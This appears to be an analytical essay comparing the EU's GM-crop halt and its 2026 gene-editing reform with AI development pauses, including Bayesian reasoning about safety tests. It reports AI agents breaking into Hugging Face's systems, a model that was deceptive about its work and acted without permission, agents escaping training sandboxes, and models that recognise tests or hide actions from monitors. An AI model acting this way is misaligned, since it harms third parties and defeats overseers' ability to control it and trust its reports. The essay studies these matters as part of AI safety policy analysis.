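Under category 1, scientists using targeted mutagenesis may replace or insert up to 20 letters of DNA at a time and delete any number, but may make no more than three such changes in the part of a gene that codes for a protein. With cisgenesis, they may insert longer sequences as long as these do not disrupt one of the plant's own genes in a way unknown in conventional breeding. A plant may have at most 20 changes in total per copy of its genome, so maize, which has two copies, could have 40, and bread wheat, which has six, could have 120.

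These limits measure how much a plant's DNA differs from what breeding could produce, not how dangerous the plant is. Changing a single letter could in principle raise the level of a natural toxin, while a plant with 41 changes may be harmless. The argument for the limits is equal treatment, meaning that if the same change could arise in a conventionally bred plant that needs no GMO assessment, the method used to make it is no reason to require one. Lawmakers also kept the ordinary safeguards. A category 1 food needs a risk assessment as a novel food if its composition has changed enough to affect its nutritional value or its level of undesirable substances.

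#### The scientific opinions behind the categories

In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council of the EU cite EFSA opinions from 2012, 2020 and 2022, but no feeding trial or field study from the halt. The evidence they cite is mainly about the kinds of mutation that occur in nature and in conventional breeding, while most of the biosafety research examined how particular GM crops affected rats, insects and soil.

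EFSA's opinions did affect the text. EFSA had warned that intragenesis, in which scientists rearrange DNA from the breeders' gene pool into new combinations, could create hazards that simple cisgenesis does not. Lawmakers therefore excluded most intragenic plants from category 1. They also followed EFSA's advice to vary the amount of data required for category 2. Companies will have to supply toxicology data only if needed to test a specific suspected risk. EFSA had defended a similar principle for the 90-day rat study. The EU has now accepted this principle for category 2 plants, but it still requires the rat study for new transgenic crops, which contain genes from species that could not interbreed with them.

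EFSA considers category 1 plants no riskier than ordinary ones, iDNES.cz reported. Detlef Weigel of the Max Planck Institute for Biology in Germany agrees with the distinction. He told Último Segundo, in *O que são alimentos editados geneticamente?* (2026), that there was no convincing scientific reason to treat an edited plant as a classic GMO if it contained no foreign DNA and its only changes could also arise naturally. He added that the categories must remain transparent and verifiable. Not all scientists accept the distinction, according to the article.

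#### The excluded traits

Parliament asked to exclude herbicide tolerance and insecticide production, according to WAM's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* (2026). Research supports the first exclusion better than the second. Lawmakers wanted to exclude herbicide tolerance because, they said, careless use can produce resistant weeds and lead farmers to spray more, "regardless of the breeding technique". The British farm-scale evaluations had likewise found that the herbicide, not the inserted gene, harmed weeds and insects.

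But this reasoning would also apply to herbicide-tolerant crops from conventional breeding, which remain outside GMO law. The exclusion treats plants with the same trait differently depending on how breeders made them, although the rest of category 1 rests on the principle that such plants should be treated alike.

The European Parliament and Council of the EU justify excluding insecticidal plants by citing possible harm to beneficial insects such as pollinators. Most of the European experiments on Bt crops found no such harm, although there were signs of changed behaviour in pollinators. The monarch research is a better argument for the exclusion, because it found differences between Bt maizes, which are a reason to assess each insecticidal plant individually.

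#### What stays the same

Transgenic crops remain under the laws of 2001 and 2003 because, according to the preamble, they might carry specific risks from the foreign gene and there is "no indication" that the current requirements need changing. Lawmakers did not discuss whether 25 years of research on transgenic crops had confirmed the suspected risks. The national opt-out also remains for both transgenic and category 2 plants. The stated reason is the "strong national, regional and local dimensions" of cultivation, not safety.

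Some of the older safeguards are weaker for category 2. The first approval still lasts ten years, but after one renewal it will normally have no time limit. National authorities or the Commission can also waive environmental monitoring if the evidence justifies it.

The largest procedural change is in category 1, where a company asks for confirmation that its plant meets the criteria instead of asking for approval. When the EU makes that decision, it uses an "advisory procedure" in which the member states' opinion does not bind the Commission, so a group of governments can no longer block a plant by withholding a qualified majority, as happened during the halt. The confirmation also allows field trials, so researchers will not need a GMO permit to test a category 1 plant outdoors.

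#### Adoption and start date

The Council of the EU adopted its position on 21 April 2026. It reported that Croatia, Hungary, Austria, Romania, Slovenia and Slovakia voted against, and that Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany abstained. The 18 countries in favour represented 66.59% of the EU's population, according to Inf'OGM, a French organisation critical of GM crops. They needed 65%, and exceeded it by about seven million people. If a supporter the size of Greece or Sweden had abstained, the law would have failed that day.

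Parliament approved the text on 17 June without amendments. The vote was 431 to 201, with 29 abstentions (Food Ingredients First, *NGT update*). The EU published the regulation on 26 June (Northern Ireland Assembly, *Published EU Acts*, 2026). It entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028. Until then, the existing GMO rules still apply to all gene-edited plants.

Austria objected that waiving risk assessment for category 1 plants violated the precautionary principle and the Biosafety Protocol, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts text governing use of new genomic techniques*. It also argued that consumers had a right to information. That information also matters for research. The Commission must report on the law between three and seven years after the first decision under it, and evaluate its effects on health and the environment two or three years after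 that. But if shoppers cannot tell which food comes from category 1 plants, researchers will find it hard to compare people who have eaten it with people who have not.

### Safety evidence or competitiveness?

Supporters of the reform named many benefits besides safety. In the preamble, lawmakers mention crops that tolerate drought or disease, lower pesticide use, food security and the competitiveness of European farming. ERA Portal Austria's *Council adopts new rules to boost sustainable and competitive EU food systems* (2026) adds that the Council aims to reduce dependence on other countries and ensure a level playing field for European businesses. Jessica Polfjärd, who guided the law through Parliament, told WAM that members had "chosen innovation, competitiveness, and food security".

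The EU also had a reason to change the law whatever the safety research had found, because inspectors could not have reliably kept unapproved gene-edited plants out of imports under the old rules. Companies outside the EU already sell or are developing such plants, including low-gluten wheat and drought-tolerant maize. In some cases no laboratory test can distinguish a gene-edited plant from one that acquired the same mutation naturally.

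The reform did not benefit transgenic crops, which is the strongest evidence that safety findings were not its main cause. Researchers have tested these crops far more extensively than gene-edited plants, many of which do not exist yet, so a reform driven by safety evidence should have benefited transgenic crops too. The timing also supports this conclusion, because EFSA had compared cisgenic plants with conventional ones in 2012, 14 years before the law changed.

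Defenders of the law can answer that it rests on a different kind of evidence. Regulators test a transgenic crop because its new gene may do something breeders have never seen in that species, whereas a category 1 plant could have come from ordinary breeding. On this view, the two need different treatment no matter how many feeding studies in rats find Bt maize safe. That is a coherent reason for separate rules, but it does not explain why the rules for transgenic crops should stay the same after so much reassuring research.

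The votes suggest that scientific opinion made the reform possible and that governments supported it for economic and climate reasons. All 27 governments had the same EFSA opinions, but nine did not vote for the law. Of the 17 member states that excluded GM crops from their whole territory in 2015, 11 supported it. Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg, the five governments that had promised in June 1999 to suspend new approvals, also supported it. None of the five had to allow transgenic crops in its fields in return.

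## What the record implies for evidence produced during an AI pause

People who argue about pausing AI have rarely asked what safety research achieved during the GM halt. The most detailed comparison of the GM halt with an AI pause, *Go Mobilize* (2023), is about protest. The essay, posted by charlieh943 on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines whether protesters could bring about an American pause in AI development, as campaigners helped bring about the halt in Europe. It deliberately leaves open whether a pause would be desirable.

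Opposition to GM crops rose steeply between 1996 and 1999. charlieh943 links the rise to the BSE epidemic and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, neither of which was evidence about GM food. Field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, partly because activists destroyed crops to make experiments more expensive. One British wheat trial needed an extra £180,000 of security.

An AI pause could also reduce the research it was meant to make time for, because researchers can't fully test a powerful model without running it. This happened on a small scale in August 2026, when OpenAI was tightening security around a new model called Astra. According to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), many training and testing jobs stayed on hold until engineers had moved them to safer systems, starting with safety research.

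The word "pause" covers several different plans. *Pause For Thought* (2023) summarises a debate among people who all considered AI dangerous but disagreed about what a pause meant. They broadly agreed that governments would ban only the most powerful new models. Existing models would stay in use, much as crops approved before the halt stayed legal. *Deconfusing Pauses* separates a moratorium, which aims to prevent very advanced AI for a long time, from slowing down, which allows time for technical solutions or new rules.

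Three views from this debate can be checked against the GM record: that reassuring evidence would not end a pause, that a pause could end once better rules were in force, and that AI and GM crops are too different to compare.

### Would reassuring evidence end a pause?

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett put the chance of a very long pause at between 10% and 50%, meaning legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date. He expected governments to extend a temporary pause by default, because he knew of no method that could prove a new AI system safe. A system might hide its intentions even from people who examined it closely. He doubted that companies could supply such proof within decades if it were required. He cited as one precedent Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power, which began as a three-month measure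 and became part of a plan to close every plant.

The GM record supports Barnett's forecast better than his explanation. Several GM crops had favourable scientific opinions before the ministers' declarations of June 1999 and were still waiting for approval in 2004. Switzerland first extended its ban so that researchers could finish their work, then kept extending it after they reported little risk.

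The impossibility of proving safety explains only part of this. Seven governments demanded proof of no adverse effect in June 1999, the kind of standard Barnett had in mind. But the five governments that went further asked for laws, and four of them still voted against GM sweet corn after the laws applied. Swiss politicians pointed to the small benefit for farmers and the lack of demand, objections that no safety study could have removed.

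The EU halt ended because the Commission could approve a crop when ministers failed to agree. The voting rule therefore mattered at least as much as the evidence. Whatever researchers found, a minority could prolong an AI pause that continued until a large majority voted to lift it, or end one that lapsed on a fixed date unless a large majority renewed it. On paper, the EU had the second kind of rule, but it had no effect until the Commission was willing to use it, and the Commission was never willing to do so for most crops intended for cultivation in Europe.

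Pressure to end an AI pause would probably be stronger than the pressure to end the GM halt. GM food offered shoppers little, whereas charlieh943 noted in 2023 that more than a quarter of the public already used AI every day. However, people could keep using the AI models they already had, which would reduce the pressure to end a pause.

Barnett argued that a long pause becomes harder to lift. Computing power would keep growing during the pause, so companies could train far more capable systems as soon as it ended. Governments that foresaw this jump might hesitate to end the pause. GM crops had no equivalent problem, since Bt11 maize was the same crop in 2004 as when Novartis applied for approval in 1999.

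### Could a pause end once better rules are in force?

One commenter on Barnett's essay wanted a moratorium that would lead to permanent restrictions on dangerous AI. Research would continue during the moratorium, and regulators could allow particular kinds of system once experts concluded they were safe. The commenter compared this to banning open-air nuclear tests while allowing laboratory work that helps engineers build better power plants.

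The GM halt gives this view some support. Governments refused the Commission's offer to resume approvals before the labelling and traceability rules were law, and they got those rules. The halt probably gave them leverage. Approvals resumed about a month after the rules began to apply.

The EU record gives weaker support to the claim that a pause ends once rules are in place. Some governments added demands about liability and coexistence when the first conditions were nearly met, and the Commission eventually acted without a majority. Anyone who wants rules to end an AI pause would have to get the pause's supporters to commit to a complete list of conditions beforehand, and those supporters might still change their minds.

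Safety research contributed little to the GM laws of 2001 and 2003, which dealt mostly with labels, record-keeping and monitoring. Much AI regulation could also go ahead without new findings, because legislators can require companies to report incidents or admit outside inspectors without knowing whether a particular model is dangerous. They do need evidence to decide how dangerous a model has to be before a company must stop training it, and what would make it safe enough to continue.

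### Are the cases too different to compare?

A commenter on *Efficacy of AI Activism*, another essay on the forum, thought it "too easy to learn wrong lessons" from restrictions on GMOs and nuclear power. The commenter wrote that AI companies might spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying and that policymakers see AI as uniquely important for national competitiveness. On this view, AI resembles railways more than GM crops. *Go Mobilize* partly agrees, noting that GM crops had little geopolitical significance, while many politicians see AI as a race between the United States and China.

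These differences mainly affect whether governments would impose a pause. The table compares features that affect what researchers could learn during a pause, using the pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic imposed on themselves in 2026.

| | EU halt on GM crops | Company pauses in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions for ending it | New laws, or undefined proof of "no adverse effect" | Better safeguards, described in general terms |
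| Who judged the evidence | EU scientific committees, then governments | Mainly the company itself |
| Use elsewhere | Farmers grew GM crops in other countries | Released models stayed in use, and rivals could keep training |
| What researchers tested | Crops whose inserted DNA stayed the same for decades | Models that companies replace within months |

Growing GM crops outside the EU greatly helped biosafety research. American and Canadian researchers could measure how much Bt pollen reached monarch caterpillars because farmers around them were growing Bt maize. If one country paused AI, its researchers could similarly learn from models abroad, provided that foreign companies gave them access. A worldwide pause would remove that source of evidence about new models, but not about existing ones.

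But learning from a technology's use elsewhere is acceptable only if the harm stays small or local. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test. Hugging Face was not running the test, and being in another country would not have protected it. The British advisers who defended the approval of GM maize could argue that releasing it was "not irreversible", but nobody can assume that about an AI system able to copy itself or attack infrastructure.

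The two cases also differ in who was worried. Charlieh943 points out that many AI researchers join the protests themselves, whereas Greenpeace and farmers led the campaign against GM crops. The EU's scientific committees mostly found the crops acceptable, and the question was whether this would persuade anyone. Research during an AI pause might not be reassuring. The closest GM precedent is the British farm-scale evaluations, which found that two of the crops reduced weeds and insects. The government opposed those two within five months of publication, so unwelcome evidence changed policy there much faster than reassuring evidence did in the EU.

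### A maize line lasts longer than an AI model

The EU approved MON 810 maize in April 1998. When the GRACE researchers fed it to rats more than 14 years later, breeders were selling it in many varieties. But the inserted DNA was the same, so a study that took four years could still inform a decision about the crop.

An AI model may be out of date before such a study has begun. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A standard 90-day rat study lasts more than three times as long.

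OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, called Astra the company's "most aligned model to date", meaning the one most likely to behave as its developers intended. Its immediate successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was more deceptive about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. A favourable result for one model therefore did not carry over even to the next. EU regulators assess each GM crop separately for a similar reason, but there are far fewer new crops to assess than new AI models.

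A pause on training would give researchers a fixed set of models to study, which is one of the best arguments for a pause. But the decision at the end would concern models that nobody had trained yet. Biosafety researchers could test the crop that was awaiting approval, while AI researchers would have to judge future models from current ones or from the safeguards that companies planned to use.

Evidence about safeguards can also become outdated. During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from the closed environments in which it trains models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet. OpenAI repaired these flaws before it resumed training. This evidence is useful, but a more capable model might find flaws that those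 agents missed, so the tests would need to be repeated with each new generation of models.

### What a clean test result is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that experts think an AI system has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and then run a test that wrongly flags 5% of safe systems. How much a clean result should reassure them depends on the test's statistical power, which is the share of dangerous systems it catches.

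Out of 1,000 such systems, 200 would be dangerous and 800 safe. The test would raise a false alarm for 40 of the safe systems and pass the other 760. The table shows the test's results for the dangerous ones.

| Share of dangerous systems caught | Dangerous systems that pass | All systems that pass | Chance that a system is dangerous after it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 860 | 12% |
| 90% | 20 | 780 | 3% |
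| 99% | 2 | 762 | 0.3% |

Passing a weak test reduces the estimated chance that a system is dangerous by less than half, but an alarm is more informative. If the test catches half of dangerous systems, an alarm raises that chance from 20% to 71%, because 100 of the 140 alarms per 1,000 systems are genuine. Decision-makers therefore have a good reason to react more strongly to bad results than to good ones, apart from any political bias.

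People who start with different beliefs can also disagree after seeing the same result, even if they all reason correctly. Suppose a pause will end once the chance of danger is below 5%. Someone who starts at 20% needs a clean result from a test that catches more than 80% of dangerous systems, while someone who starts at 50% needs one from a test that catches more than 95%.

Repeating a test helps only if the second attempt can catch what the first one missed. If a system has passed a test that catches half of dangerous systems, and the chance that it is dangerous is now about 12%, passing a second, independent test that also catches half would lower that chance to about 6%. If the second test misses the same systems as the first, the chance stays at about 12%. Many studies with the same blind spot can therefore look like a large body of evidence while providing little more than a single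 study would.

### How good are the actual tests?

*Path to Astra* describes a test based on the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking tasks and left the surrounding security systems as bait, to see whether a model would attack them instead of solving its task. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, while Astra never did.

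The older model served much the same purpose as the toxic rice in the SAFOTEST feeding trials. Its behaviour showed that the test could detect a model that broke the rules openly and often, but not how well the test would detect one that broke them rarely, or only when there were signs it would not be caught.

Researchers would need about 3,000 clean runs to show that a model misbehaves in fewer than one run in 1,000, by the same 3/n rule that applies to the feeding trials. A feeding trial with 3,000 rats would be huge, but a company can run a model thousands of times, so small samples, one of the main weaknesses of the feeding trials, are a much easier problem for AI researchers.

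Choosing what to test is harder. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff trying out a model built for long tasks encountered kinds of failure that the company's existing tests did not cover, so running those tests more times would not have helped. The company paused access, designed new tests around the failures and restored limited access.

### Models that recognise a test

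Unlike a maize plant, an AI model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested, for example because the task looks artificial. A dangerous model could then pass the test by behaving well until after its release.

Suppose a test catches 90% of the dangerous systems that do not recognise it, while those that do recognise it pass as often as safe systems. If half of the 200 dangerous systems recognise the test, 95 of those 100 will pass, along with 10 of the other 100. Of the 865 systems that pass, 105 (12%) will be dangerous. The test is then about as useful as one that catches half of all dangerous systems.

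If all the dangerous systems recognise the test, 190 of them pass, and the chance that a passing system is dangerous is 190 ÷ 950, or 20%. The experts have learned nothing from the result. If the dangerous systems behave so carefully that they never set off an alarm, that chance rises slightly, to 21%. Running the test thousands more times would not help, just as using more rats would not have corrected for the unmatched potatoes in Pusztai's experiment.

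In guidelines of 29 September 2026, OpenAI advised developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that would block further work, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and people can read it for signs that a model has recognised a test. OpenAI also recommended hiding this reasoning from the automated graders that reward models during training. Otherwise, models might learn to write reasoning that looks good to the grader and conceals what they are doing.

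These measures would help, but a model might detect a test without writing that down, so the share of runs in which it mentions a test probably underestimates the share in which it detects one. This problem is the best support for Barnett's pessimism, because more testing of the same kind cannot solve it.

Some kinds of evidence are still possible. Researchers can check whether a closed environment would hold even a model that tried to escape. They can also study what models do in ordinary use. By late October 2026, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Such records are valuable for the same reason as monitoring GM food after sale, and they have the same drawback, since they record harm only after it has happened.

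### The pauses of 2026

According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had committed in advance, in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, to pausing development of any model that posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

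The condition for resuming was much vaguer. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced on 7 August that Astra might be at the Critical level and said it would slow development until it had the "right safeguards". The table shows what the two companies wanted before they resumed work. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

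| Pause | What stopped | What the company wanted first |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks in summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Safer training environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | "more evidence of alignment" |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Stronger barriers against escape |
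| Anthropic, November to January (planned) | The first stage of training its latest model | Enough progress on safety |

On 18 August OpenAI did not specify how much more evidence of alignment its largest run needed, or what result would keep the run on hold. It restarted the run ten days later, after introducing new safety and security requirements. Those requirements may have been good, but outsiders could not check whether the company had met its condition for restarting, because it had not published a measurable one.

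Anthropic's position also changed during the year. In August it said its most capable models would not need a pause if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its latest model. He said that no particular incident had caused the delay and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The delay will continue if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January. The pause therefore has a review date, which the GM halt lacked, but Anthropic has not stated how it will judge its progress.

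### Who decides that the safeguards are enough?

In all four cases, the company that paused also decided when to resume. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before each new stage of development, and names an internal advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board that may check the decisions. These bodies may be strict, but they belong to the organisation that loses money while a model is delayed.

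OpenAI let two outside organisations that evaluate AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal systems. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its released products. METR and Redwood published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training had resumed, and said they had not verified the fixes.

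These pauses may have been shorter than the GM halt because the companies that paused had more to lose by waiting. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, while the EU halt lasted more than five years. OpenAI and Anthropic lose ground to competitors during their own pauses. The governments that blocked GM crops lost little, and most of the losses fell on seed companies and on farmers who wanted the crops. A company therefore has an incentive to accept weak evidence and resume too early, while a government that loses little by waiting can reject strong evidence for years.

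Independent judges would reduce the first danger. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei calls for compulsory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and for outside evaluators who work inside AI companies with nearly the same access as employees. The GM record suggests that such independence would reduce the second danger less. EFSA was independent of the seed companies and issued dozens of favourable opinions, but too few governments changed their votes.

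### Setting an exit condition in advance

In November 2026 OpenAI came closer to proposing an exit condition. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on developers to agree on measures of AI progress and on how much monitoring had to improve before a model could cross each threshold. On 30 November OpenAI's leaders proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, to be raised as safeguards improve, according to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026). The first threshold would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor what its model does.

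OpenAI suggested perplexity, among other tests, as a measure of capability. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gave the word that came next a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10. The measure is useful because researchers can calculate it for any model that predicts text.

The proposal also has serious weaknesses, which InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes. Pachocki himself acknowledged that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

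Amodei rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", but he wants a law that blocks the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved correspondingly. If the law left "correspondingly" undefined, the condition would be as open to dispute as the demand for proof that GM crops had no adverse effect.

A safety case is one way to make such a condition more definite. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. The developer has to set out its claims and evidence, so a critic can challenge a particular step. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. A safety case would also need a judge who knows what "acceptably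 safe" means.

Some conditions are partly political. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes the company as saying that nobody should let AI improve itself without human involvement until it is safe, and that the decision must also depend on "informed democratic choices". OpenAI rightly acknowledges that science can't settle the whole question. But this creates two conditions, and the GM halt shows how the second can delay a decision long after scientists think they have met the first. Supporters of such a rule would need to say which elected body makes the choice, and when.

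The GM and AI records together suggest what an exit condition should specify:

- **The result:** for example, no unauthorised action in 3,000 runs of a named test.
- **The test's power:** researchers could train models with known hidden faults and measure how many the test catches. Deliberate faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so the true figure could be lower.
- **Test recognition:** how often a model may show signs of recognising the test before the result stops counting.
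- **The judge:** an outside body that can repeat the test and check repairs before training resumes.
- **Expiry:** which changes to a model make the earlier evidence invalid.
- **The default:** what happens if the people responsible cannot agree by a fixed date.

Among the GM studies, the British farm-scale evaluations came closest to this, but the government had not said beforehand how large a loss of weeds would be unacceptable. This omission was manageable because the losses in beet and oilseed rape were clear, but a borderline result could have reopened the argument.

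A fixed date is useful only if somebody can enforce it. The Commission never approved maize 1507 for cultivation in the EU, even though the law required it to and a court had already ruled against its delay.
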